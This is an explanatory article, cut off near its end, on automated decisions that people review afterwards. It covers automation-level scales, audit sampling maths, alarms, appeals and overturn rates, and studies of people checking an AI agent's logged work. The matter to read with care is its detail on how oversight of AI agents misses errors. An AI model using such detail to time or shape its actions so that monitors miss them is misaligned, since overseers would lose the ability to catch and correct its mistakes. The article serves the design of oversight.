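# Decision automation with human review after the fact

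## What decision automation is and how it differs from augmentation

In decision automation, software makes decisions and carries them out without waiting for a person. For example, a bank's system may approve or decline a card payment, and an online shop's system may refuse a refund. These systems may use machine learning or fixed rules. In review after the fact, or post-hoc review, people examine a decision only once it has taken effect, usually because it came up in a random check, set off an alarm or drew a complaint.

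In augmentation, the more familiar arrangement, software supplies facts or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. That person has a chance to catch the software's mistakes before they do harm. In automation, no one reviews the decision before it takes effect, so control depends on how many mistakes people find later and how much of the damage they can still repair.

### Support, augmentation and automation

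Gartner, a business research and advisory firm, sorts the uses of AI in decisions into three classes by who makes the final choice. Starita (2021) describes them in *Would You Let Artificial Intelligence Make Your Pay Decisions?* In decision support, the system supplies information and a person makes the decision. In decision augmentation, the system recommends one or more options and a person chooses. In decision automation, the system makes the decision.

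Gartner returned to the scheme in a 2024 guide, *When to Augment Decisions With Artificial Intelligence*, which describes people reviewing machines' decisions afterwards to keep control of complex systems. The guide's examples are medical diagnosis for support, financial investment for augmentation, and choosing the next step in a digital order for automation. Its augmentation category is loose, covering cases where a machine suggests and a human decides as well as cases where a human suggests and the machine decides. The difference matters because it affects who can stop a mistake. The word "augmentation" is clearer if it covers only cases where the human decides.

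The guide also divides the range into seven levels: human, advisory, recommendation, approval, veto, audit and autonomous. Near the human end, the decision maker picks which data to look at. Further along, designers choose the data in advance and the system proposes the decision. At the approval level, a person must explicitly accept the decision before it takes effect. This requirement for prior approval ends at the veto level, where a person must explicitly reject the decision to stop it. From that level on, the decision goes ahead if no one acts. People routinely review past decisions at the audit level, but review only exceptions at the autonomous level. Gartner warns companies not to treat the autonomous level as a goal in itself, and allows for different levels within a single decision.

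Gartner (2026) offers a newer scheme for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Its four levels are observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. It has no veto level, so an agent goes straight from needing approval for every action to acting alone within set limits, while people review exceptions, audit logs and aggregated outcomes.

A system classed as augmentation may still determine the decisions in practice. Staff with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, may approve whatever the system recommends. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, uses the borrowed term "quasi-automation" for this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England,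 adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions and frequently followed the tool. That alone is weak evidence of bias, since officers ought to agree with the tool when it is right. Still, the EDPS's advice from such cases seems sensible: where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as if it were acting alone.

### The ten-level scale and its critics

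Ranking automation by level is much older than Gartner's guide. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave engineers a ten-level scale that is still in use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put a version into its 2003 design standard. In the FAA's *Automation* chapter, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.

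From level 7 up, the person hears of the action only afterwards, if at all. The level 7 system "executes an action and then informs the user". At level 8 it informs the user "only upon user request", at level 9 "only if the system decides it is necessary", and at level 10 it "acts autonomously without human intervention". Level 9 is awkward for later review because, unless someone outside complains, the reviewers learn of a mistake only if the system that made it also reports it.

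The main criticism of such scales is that putting human and machine at opposite ends of a single line leads designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020) makes this argument in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and proposes separate axes for automation and human control. A surgical robot and an airbag are both highly automated, but the robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts, while the airbag must act too quickly for any human control. Shneiderman also notes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

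Shneiderman argues from examples and offers no measurements, but his point also applies to review after the fact. If two shops both run their refunds at level 7, the one with complete logs and a working off switch has far more control over them. Gartner asks for similar safeguards at its own top level: continuous monitoring, a quick way to roll actions back, and circuit breakers that halt an agent once it crosses a threshold.

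Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object instead that the scale presents the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, when they think it is a change in kind. At level 5 the human is a "gate", and nothing happens without their approval. At level 6 the human is a "switch" who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. Gartner draws its line between approval and veto at the same point.

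### In, on and over the loop

Many writers on AI oversight use the image of a loop instead of numbered levels. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D define the terms this way in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and warn that someone over the loop sees harm to individuals late. An average can look good even when the system treats a few hundred people badly.

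Writers use "in the loop" and related terms in different ways. Gartner's *Increase Human and Machine Intelligence Through Reciprocal Augmentation* uses a further term, "out of the loop", for supply-chain work such as forecasting and factory scheduling. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists use "in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples on request and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the image is harmful because it lets writers suggest safety without saying what the person does. For example, "human in the loop" on a product page does not tell a buyer whether a person must approve a refusal before it takes effect.

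The schemes line up roughly like this:

| What the person does | Gartner, 2024 | Sheridan and Verplank | Gartner, 2026 | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides, with or without information and advice | Human, advisory, recommendation | 1–4 | Observe, advise | In the loop |
| Must say yes before the action | Approval | 5 | Act with approval | In the loop |
| May say no within a set time | Veto | 6 | No equivalent | On the loop |
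| Looks afterwards, if at all | Audit, autonomous | 7–10 | Act autonomously | On the loop for exceptions, over the loop for totals |

### Live help and later review

A person "on the loop" may be watching a screen live or reading last week's logs, and Baum and Laux distinguish between the two. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors the system in real time and can step in before its output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reads logs every day or runs an audit every week, then changes the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting a setting or ordering new training. Baum and Laux add a third mode, anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them as they see how it behaves.

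Oversight is synchronous if a person can change the decision before it takes effect, however long the delay. If a shop holds the day's refusals overnight and a clerk reads them before they go out, the oversight is synchronous because the clerk can still stop any of them. Live help is also synchronous. When a driverless car pauses and requests directions from a remote worker, the worker is taking part in a decision that is still open.

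In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. The students already had those answers, so the feedback could only help with later ones. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

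Baum and Laux hold that asynchronous oversight cannot alter the individual decision. This is true causally, but a reviewer can often make a second decision that cancels the first, for example by paying a refund or reopening an account. How far this helps depends on reversibility, the share of the harm from a wrong decision that people can still undo when they find the error.

### One refund request, handled four ways

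Suppose a customer asks for a $60 refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. The shop accepts claims within 30 days of delivery. Its software mistakenly counts from the day of the order, so it puts this claim at day 34 instead of day 27.

Under decision support, the software shows a clerk the order, the customer's photograph, the shop's policy and its own count of the days. The clerk weighs these and decides. If the delivery date is on the screen, the clerk has a fair chance of noticing that the count is wrong and can correct it before answering the customer.

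Under augmentation, the software flags the claim as too late and recommends a refusal, but no refusal goes out until the clerk decides. The clerk can stop the error by opening the delivery record, but the recommendation gives them a reason not to check. Prior approval is much the same, since the software drafts the refusal and sends it only after the clerk approves it.

With a veto window, the software adds the refusal to a list and sends it half an hour later unless a supervisor cancels it. This gives the shop time to stop the error, but the refusal still goes out if the supervisor is at lunch. Afterwards, the shop cannot tell whether the supervisor agreed with the refusal or was away.

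Under full automation, the refusal reaches the customer in seconds, and the customer is the first person to see it. The customer knows when the kettle arrived but may not know how the shop counts the days. Someone may later find the error, pay the $60 and fix the date rule, but only after the refusal has gone out. By then, the same fault will have affected other customers with slow deliveries. The number affected grows with the detection delay, the time between a fault's first wrong decision and its discovery.

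### Why organisations automate, and which decisions

Organisations accept this because automation has many benefits. Starita lists speed, consistency and scalability (the ability to handle a growing volume of decisions). In *The Art of Knowing How to Leverage Decision Intelligence*, a set of slides for Gartner, Schulte (2021) adds lower costs, closer compliance with company policy and more staff time for harder work.

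Prior approval also has weaknesses. Gartner warns that it can degrade under time pressure and fatigue, and that it then gives a false sense of safety. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss a loan-servicing agent whose human reviewer judges 300 proposals a day. Over an eight-hour shift with no breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each, so the reviewer is there mainly to take the blame.

The kettle software makes the same error every time, which spreads the harm further than a tired clerk's scattered errors would, but also leaves a pattern that an attentive reviewer could spot.

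To choose which decisions to automate, Starita offers a test with two variables. Time is the span between noticing a threat or opportunity and acting on it. It runs from microseconds in high-frequency trading to weeks for pay decisions and months or years for a merger. Complexity runs through four grades:

- Simple situations are stable, with clear cause and effect, as in payroll processing or call routing.
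- Complicated ones need expert analysis, as with insurance fraud.
- Complex ones have many interdependent parts, as in a supply-chain disruption.
- Chaotic ones have unknown causes, as in a stock market crash.

Automation suits simple decisions due within a few seconds to 15 minutes. Augmentation suits complicated decisions, or those due within minutes or hours. Decision support suits complex and chaotic decisions, and any that are not urgent. Many pay decisions belong in this last group, although Starita expects that experience may lead some firms to automate a few of them.

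The test leaves out the consequences of a wrong decision, which others put first. The FAA tells designers that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Schulte would automate decisions that are well understood, repeatable and of manageable risk. S&P Global (2026), a financial data firm, expects automation to grow among repetitive decisions of low risk and low complexity.

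Anyone assessing the risk of automating a decision has to specify who bears that risk. Schulte's list of decisions that organisations already automate includes mortgage approvals and welfare eligibility. A single welfare claim poses little risk to the agency, but the claimant may need the money for that month's rent.

Speed is also a poor guide to whether a decision can be reversed. Shneiderman observes that trading algorithms have caused losses of billions of dollars in minutes, but that market managers with adequate trade logs can often repair the damage. A pacemaker also acts fast, but its mistakes may be permanent. A decision can easily pass Gartner's test even if finding a mistake a week later would be too late to undo the harm.

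### Three routes into review

A finished decision can reach a human reviewer through an audit sample, an exception or an appeal. An audit sample is a set of past decisions, usually chosen at random, that people re-examine. An exception is a case that a rule, an alarm or the system itself flags for human attention. An appeal is a request by the affected person for somebody to look at the decision again. Reviewers need a record in all three cases, and Schulte recommends logging the input, the decision and the result. In the kettle case the input matters most, because without it the reviewer would see the refusal but not the date the software had used.

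Exceptions depend on someone having foreseen the problem. The EDPS warns that a system may detect that it is very uncertain and still proceed if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over. The kettle software would not even detect any uncertainty, since 34 is clearly more than 30.

Appeals can reveal mistakes the organisation hasn't noticed, so it is odd that Gartner leaves them out of what people review at its top level. But they depend on the customer suspecting a mistake and thinking $60 worth the trouble. They also mostly reveal mistakes that hurt the customer. If the fault had made the shop pay claims it should have refused, few customers would have reported it.

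An organization that relies on exceptions and appeals alone reviews only some of its decisions, and these are not typical of the rest. A random sample avoids this bias, though a small one can easily miss a rare fault.

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that people reverse. When people check only some decisions, this rate is easy to misread unless one knows whether it refers to reviews or appeals. If the shop refuses 10,000 claims in a month, 200 customers appeal, and staff reverse 120 of those refusals, the overturn rate on appeal is 60 percent. If staff also re-examine 200 refusals at random and reverse 10, the overturn rate on review is 5 percent. The random sample suggests that about 500 of the 10,000 refusals were mistakes, so treating 60 percent as the software's error rate would overstate it twelvefold, and counting only the 120 reversals on appeal would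 miss most of the mistakes.

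## What later review can catch, in theory

Prior approval takes staff time on every decision and makes everyone wait. Later review takes less time because staff check only a few decisions, but it lets most mistakes take effect. Simple arithmetic shows whether the time saved outweighs the harm from those mistakes in a given case, and how long a fault can run before a random check finds it.

### The cost of approving and the cost of checking later

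The comparison below uses invented figures for illustration. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision, c the cost of one review, and d the cost of delaying one decision for approval. Reviewers who check decisions before they take effect catch a share s1 of the errors. Reviewers who check afterwards see only a share q of the decisions, catch a share s2 of the errors among them, and can undo a share v of the harm.

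Prior approval then costs c + d per decision, plus pL(1 − s1) for the errors that reviewers miss. Later review costs qc per decision, plus pL(1 − q·s2·v) for the harm that nobody repairs. Approval is cheaper when

pL(s1 − q·s2·v) > (1 − q)c + d

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents. The right side is what approval costs in extra reviews and delay.

Suppose software gets 0.5 percent of decisions wrong, a review costs $2, and waiting for approval costs another $1. Staff can either approve every decision beforehand or audit 1 percent afterward. Either way they catch 80 percent of the errors in the decisions they review, but a later audit can undo only half the harm. Approval then costs $2.98 more per decision than auditing and reduces the expected loss per decision by 0.398 percent of the cost of a wrong decision, so it is cheaper overall once a wrong decision costs more than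 about $749. On these figures, a shop should let software decide $60 refunds, and an insurer should have a person approve $5,000 claims.

Changing one figure at a time moves the break-even loss as follows:

| Figure changed | From | To | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $749 |
| Error chance, p | 0.5% | 1% | $374 |
| Review cost, c | $2 | $4 | $1,246 |
| Delay cost, d | $1 | $5 | $1,754 |
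| Catch rate before, s1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | $1,505 |
| Catch rate after, s2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | $747 |
| Reversible share, v | 0.5 | 1 | $753 |
| Audited share, q | 1% | 10% | $737 |
| Audited share, q | 1% | 100% | $500 |

The quality of the later review hardly matters in this table, because staff who look at 1 percent of decisions can correct at most 1 percent of the errors. At the break-even loss, auditing one decision costs $2 and recovers about $1.50 of harm on average, so the corrections alone don't cover the cost of a small audit. The audit is worth having only if someone uses the errors it finds to fix their cause, which protects everyone the fault would have affected later.

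Whether harm can be reversed matters far more when staff review every decision. If they can undo all the harm and spot errors equally well before and after a decision takes effect, reviewing every decision afterwards is always better than reviewing every decision beforehand, because it corrects the same errors without the delay.

The result also depends on whose loss goes into L. A benefits agency that counts only its own losses may never find approval worthwhile.

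### Where the figures come from

The effort that review takes depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, compares the effort of checking an output with the effort of producing it. A tool is worth using even if people review everything when checking is much easier, as when software copies fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Deeper review also takes more effort. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), early checks find the obvious errors, and later ones require independent recalculation or an outside expert.

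*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts from a model that this cost will matter more over time. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts keep the cost of verifying it high. Firms under pressure to automate would then deploy systems without checking them. In the kettle shop, for example, if the volume of claims grows tenfold and the audit team stays the same size, q falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent without anyone deciding to lower it.

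Reviewers catch more errors the longer they look. Lijo (2026) models this in *Counting the Bandages* with a formula from search theory. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, catching 80 percent of errors takes about eight minutes and catching 95 percent takes about fifteen. At $15 an hour, eight minutes of review costs $2.

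In Lijo's main example, a missed error adds 600 minutes of later work, and a caught one takes ten minutes to repair. Checking then saves time only if the system's error rate is above about 0.85 percent. Above that threshold, reviewers who know the error rate and want to minimise total time check less as the system improves, so errors get through at the same 0.85 percent rate however good it is. If reviewers wrongly believe the system errs a tenth as often as it does, they check too little. When the true error rate is above about 8.5 percent, they appear to save 12 minutes a task but lose 33.5 once someone has dealt with the extra errors.

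The 0.8 catch rate is therefore a convenient assumption, and experiments on human and machine reviewers are a better source for real rates. The assumed rate can determine the result. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for when business agents should hand cases to people. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases that went to people rose by 23 points to 76 percent, and 311 of the policies sent every case to review.

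Reversibility is hard to quantify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes, defends and tests software, ranks it as the most important criterion for automating an action, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns against judging reversibility by whether the command has an undo button. A programmer can restore an old version of a file, but that does not retract a release that customers have already installed. The paper proposes labelling each class of action in advance as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, with more independent review beforehand for actions that are harder to repair. In practice, v also shrinks over time. A shop can still pay a refund after a month, but by then the customer may have bought another kettle elsewhere and stopped using the shop.

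*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, no amount of spending makes prior approval possible, so the organisation must either let the system act without it or leave the task unautomated.

### When errors spread

The formula above treats each error as separate. On that assumption the cheapest amount of review is always all or nothing, since if reviewing one decision pays, so does reviewing the next. Darapaneni and colleagues reach the same result in a model of AI agents and then drop the assumption. They write the cost per action as

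c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the organisation should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If β is positive and h is below c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1.

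With β at 1.5, an agent whose expected harm is 0.3 times the cost of a review should take 78 percent of its actions without one. If the harm is 0.8 times the cost, the figure drops to 8 percent. If the harm is less than a quarter of the cost, the formula gives no review at all, even though errors spread. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these parameters for a real system, so the numbers are no guide to policy. The formula still offers a useful reason to review some decisions with low expected harm, which is that an unnoticed error can cause others. In their example, a purchasing agent misreads one supplier's page and places forty bad orders before anyone looks.

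### How long a random audit takes to find a fault

If a share p of decisions is wrong, a decision drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent draws are all correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that an audit of n decisions contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a day and staff re-examine 200 of them at random. An update introduces a fault that makes 0.1 percent of decisions wrong, or 20 a day. The chance that a day's audit includes at least one of these errors is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. On average, the audit will take 1/0.18, or about 5.5 days, to find the first error, and by then the fault will have affected about 110 people. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

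How quickly the audit finds the fault depends a good deal on luck, so the time can be well above or below the average. The audit has a better than even chance of finding the fault within four days, but one time in twenty it will still have missed it after 15 days and 300 people.

The number of people affected depends mostly on the share of decisions audited. Each wrong decision has a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, so on average about 100 occur before one is, and waiting for the whole day's batch brings this to 110. A fault ten times rarer would take about ten times as long to find but would affect about the same number of people. To reduce that number, the organisation has to audit more decisions. Auditing 2,000 a day would cut the average wait to just over a day and the number affected to about 23, but at $2 a review it would raise the daily cost from $400 to $4,000.

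Reviewers who miss errors lengthen the average wait. If they catch 80 percent of the errors in the decisions they review, the wait in the original case grows to 6.8 days and the number of people affected grows to about 135.

Reviewers can also recognise an error without realising that it comes from a new fault. Suppose the system got 0.5 percent of decisions wrong before the update, so that the audit found about one error a day, and the fault raises this to 1.2. A reviewer who reads each case closely may notice that a customer's delivery date is missing from the calculation and ask why. A manager who looks only at the totals will see nothing for months. Over 100 days the old system would produce about 100 errors in the sample, give or take 10, and the faulty one about 120. The excess starts to stand out from chance at roughly that point, when the fault has already affected 2,000 people. Audits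 reveal new faults much faster when reviewers record what kind of mistake they found.

A clean audit is weak reassurance. If 200 audited decisions contain no errors, we can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free decisions needed to show that the rate is below some level is about 3 divided by that level. Lijo's threshold of 0.85 percent requires 352 in a row, all on the same kind of task. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1 percent requires almost 3,000, or 15 days of the audit above. If the company updates the software every fortnight, it will replace each version before that audit is complete.

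Repeating an audit helps if the misses are independent. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and spots a defect in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given defective control is 32 percent in one year and about 69 percent over three. But an auditor who missed a defect because they misunderstood the control may well miss it again the next year, and then the later inspections raise the chance of catching it by much less.

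### Targeted samples and alarms

Random audits spend most of their time on correct decisions, so reviewers can catch more errors by looking where errors are more likely. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a measure of bias in each one. Reviewing the top 5 percent found 55 percent of the candidates whom the system had harmed, compared with 6 percent for a random sample of the same size. But the top 1 percent already included half of the harmed candidates, so reviewing the next 4 percent added only about five percentage points, hardly better than chance. This kind of ranking helps reviewers find the errors its designers knew how to measure, but leaves the rest scattered among the other decisions.

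Systems can also report how confident they are in each answer, and reviewers can start with the doubtful ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that these reports are informative but poorly calibrated, with most models too confident. Reviewing mainly the doubtful answers therefore misses confident mistakes, such as the kettle refusal. Choi, Kuai and colleagues instead divide the answers into groups by confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's results by its size. The resulting estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly off.

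How reviewers divide their effort still matters. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a model that answered 80.5 percent of a set of test questions correctly. With 200 answers checked, taking equal numbers from every group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because too many checks went to tiny groups. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced that to 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping answers by confidence score helped little in estimating the overall error rate.

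They also tested whether a second AI model could replace most of the human checking. This judge model makes mistakes too, so people must label some answers to measure how often it accepts wrong ones and rejects right ones. This approach needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. The reason is that a judge can have high overall accuracy without detecting errors. If a system is right 99.5 percent of the time, a judge that approves everything is also right 99.5 percent of the time but catches no errors. These results concern estimating an error rate, and a judge that is useless for that might still help by flagging some bad decisions for people to review.

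Alarms can cover every decision, as long as they track something that software can count. In the example above, suppose the system normally refuses 1,000 of the 20,000 claims a day and the fault adds 20 wrongful refusals a day. Chance alone moves the daily total by about 31, so the increase would take nine or ten days to stand out, longer than a random audit with attentive reviewers would take. But if all 20 fall on customers in remote areas, who make 400 claims a day and normally get 20 refusals, that group's refusals double, and an alarm tracking them would sound the next morning.

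The shop would first have to think of tracking remote areas. It could track many groups at once, but if each of 20 alarms has a 2.5 percent chance of sounding falsely in a given week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 40 percent. Staff who investigate a false alarm most fortnights may stop taking the alarms seriously.

Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection, where the aim is to find a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, add a penalty for each observation, which makes the problem much like an audit. One method they describe keeps a running estimate of the probability that the process has already changed. While this estimate is low, the method skips observations, but the estimate still rises because a change might have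 occurred in the meantime. The method starts taking observations once the estimate passes a lower threshold (0.2 in one example) and raises the alarm at an upper one (0.9 in the same example). Their own extension works without a prior guess about when changes tend to occur.

Both versions clearly beat choosing observations by coin toss. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the two-threshold method can skip more than half of the observations before a change and still be within 10 percent of the best possible delay, at least for normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm rates. For an audit team, this suggests reading few decisions in quiet periods and many more as soon as something looks odd.

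In theory, when false alarms are already rare, each further tenfold reduction in them adds only a fixed delay to finding a fault. The delay grows much faster as the data before and after the fault appears become more alike. The standard methods also assume that someone can describe both states in advance, which is hard to do for a fault that nobody has imagined.

### What appeals show and what they hide

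A 1984 article on how the US Congress oversees government agencies likened two kinds of oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. Patrols look for problems, as random audits do, while a fire alarm does nothing until somebody pulls it, like an appeals process. Congress prefers to let third parties monitor agencies, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*.

Shavell (1995) makes a good economic case for this in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. He points out that the losing side often knows the decision was wrong, and that an appeals process uses that knowledge. It is also cheap, because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that people bring. In the example with the faulty update, if one in ten of the 20 people wrongly refused each day complained, the shop would hear from two on the first day, well before the audit was likely to find anything.

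The weakness of relying on appeals is that they reveal wrongly refused refunds but not wrongly granted ones, so the reviewed cases are not typical. The same happens in policing. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005) observes that a guilty suspect does not complain that the police failed to make an arrest.

An organisation that judges a system by its complaints will be tempted to make it more generous. A refund system that approves everything would draw no appeals and could be wrong thousands of times a month. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, studied this incentive in human officials, who may give in to a demand to avoid a complaint. In his model, organisations respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints, delaying decisions and biasing oversight against the public. These responses are efficient in the model, but they harm people with legitimate complaints.

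Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calls this the problem of selective labels. Random audits do not fully solve it, because an auditor can check whether the bank applied its rules to a refused applicant but cannot observe whether that person would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse.

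Past human decisions are a poor substitute for that experiment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases in which the person who made the original decision, such as a judge, knew things that never entered the record. The data then support only a range of estimates for how well an algorithm would have done. Getting a single estimate requires also assuming that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every type of case had some chance of selection.

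### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The shop with 500 wrongful refusals a month, where 120 of 200 appeals succeeded, might add an appeal button to every refusal. Suppose that the next month it received 3,000 appeals, 300 of them from customers who had been wrongly refused, and staff judged them all correctly. The overturn rate would fall from 60 percent to 10. The software would be no more accurate than before, but more than twice as many people would get their money back. A manager who watched only the overturn rate would wrongly conclude that the software had greatly improved.

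Legal scholars have argued about the same problem in court cases since 1984, when Priest and Klein pointed out that disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Each side estimates, with some error, how far the facts are from the legal standard. When the facts are close to the standard, a modest difference in these estimates can lead the plaintiff to expect a 50 percent chance of winning while the defendant puts it at 16 percent, so they go to trial. The same difference gives chances of 2.2 and 0.1 percent when the facts are far from the standard, and the two sides settle. Most trials are therefore close cases, and plaintiffs tend to win about half of them, whatever the other disputes look like.

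Klerman and Lee find that the evidence largely confirms the basic claim about selection but gives only modest support to the prediction of 50 percent. They also reject Priest and Klein's conclusion that win rates carry no information about the law or the quality of cases. The same is probably true of appeals against automated decisions, so a sudden change in the overturn rate is worth investigating, even though the rate itself reveals little about accuracy. The same caution applies to published rates in content moderation and health insurance.

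### Reversals as a minimum count

Appeals are a bad way to estimate the number of errors, but they can set a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, develop this idea for social media platforms that remove posts automatically. All three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, with no test on real records.

Let D be the number of removals in some group, R the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and F the unknown number of wrongful removals. If every reversal is genuine, R cannot exceed F, because each reversal belongs to a different removal that the platform itself concluded was wrong. The reversed removals are therefore a subset of the wrongful ones.

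R is a minimum for F no matter who appeals. If only angry or well-informed users appeal, R will be further below F. If a share ε of the reversals did not correct real errors, for instance because staff restored a post out of goodwill, the minimum drops to (1 − ε)R.

The platform can compare this minimum with its error budget, the share of wrongful removals it has said it will tolerate. In the paper's example, a platform removes one million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has an error budget of 3 percent. The reversals alone amount to 4.7 percent of removals, so the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if more than 17,000 of the reversals (36.2 percent) were mistaken or otherwise not genuine. A critic can work this out from the two counts and the published target, without reviewing any posts.

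The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Every reversal counted must concern a removal in the same group. If reversals in March include posts removed in February, the comparison fails.
- The platform must count each removal only once.
- The second reviewer must use the same evidence, the same policy and the same standard. A reversal based on new evidence does not show that the original decision was wrong.
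- The second reviewer must be competent, apart from the share ε of reversals that the calculation already discounts.
- The platform must have set the budget in advance, for this group of decisions, and independently of the appeals.

"Wrong" here means contrary to the platform's own policy, so the bound cannot show that the policy itself is bad. When the check finds a problem, Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation and advise checking for them first. For example, a table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with bulk corrections. Finding a mismatch is still useful, because a platform that cannot match its reversals to its removals does not know which decisions its published accuracy figure describes.

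The check can give an early warning because the count of reversals only goes up. In the example, the platform exceeds its budget once 64 percent of the eventual reversals have arrived. If it were heading for 150,000 reversals, it would exceed the budget after 20 percent. Looking at the count every day creates no statistical problem, because the count is a valid minimum on any day.

A low count of reversals doesn't prove that few decisions were wrong, because it has other possible causes. Users may not know that they can appeal, or may have given up on the platform. Reviewers may apply the policy wrongly in the same way as the software, and so uphold its mistakes. The platform can also lower the count by granting fewer appeals, without improving its decisions. In the shop's case, 120 reversals in 10,000 refusals mean that at least 1.2 percent of the refusals were wrong. That would breach an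 error budget of 1 percent, but the shop would pass with a budget of 3 percent even though its true error rate was 5 percent.

In some cases the check could not have found a problem. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3 percent budget, however bad the software is. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such results as "uninformative", separately from cases where the check could have found a breach but did not.

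Comparing the number of reversals with the results of a random audit tests the audit and the records. To judge the software, the platform has to compare the audit's estimate with a target. Suppose the audit gives an upper limit for the number of wrongful removals, with 97.5 percent confidence, and the platform raises an alarm if reversals exceed it. The true number is at least as large as the number of reversals, so an alarm means that the true number is also above the limit and the audit was wrong. If all the assumptions hold, the chance of an alarm is at most 2.5 percent, however good or bad the software is. If the software gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, the limit rises too and the platform raises no alarm.

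Content moderation has an advantage over refunds because other people can see the posts a platform leaves up. They can report violations that the software missed, so confirmed reports set a minimum on the number of those errors as well. In another of the paper's examples, a platform removes one million posts and later confirms 140,000 violations that it had left up. Even if every removal was right, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7 percent, and could not have met a target of 95 percent. The platform has to count removals by every route, including any outside the automated system, or the figure will be too low. Nobody outside a shop sees the refund claims it wrongly paid, so the shop has to rely on its own audits and alarms to find those errors.

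## Experiments on people and models checking AI decisions

Review works only if reviewers notice the errors in the decisions they read. The calculations so far mostly use a detection rate of 80 percent. In recent experiments, people who checked an AI agent's finished work caught roughly 40 to 65 percent of its errors, even though they had only a few cases to check and knew the work might be wrong.

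### Reading an agent's record of its work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser and writes code for its user. The agent records its plan, actions and stated reasons, along with screenshots of the pages it visited. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with such agents.

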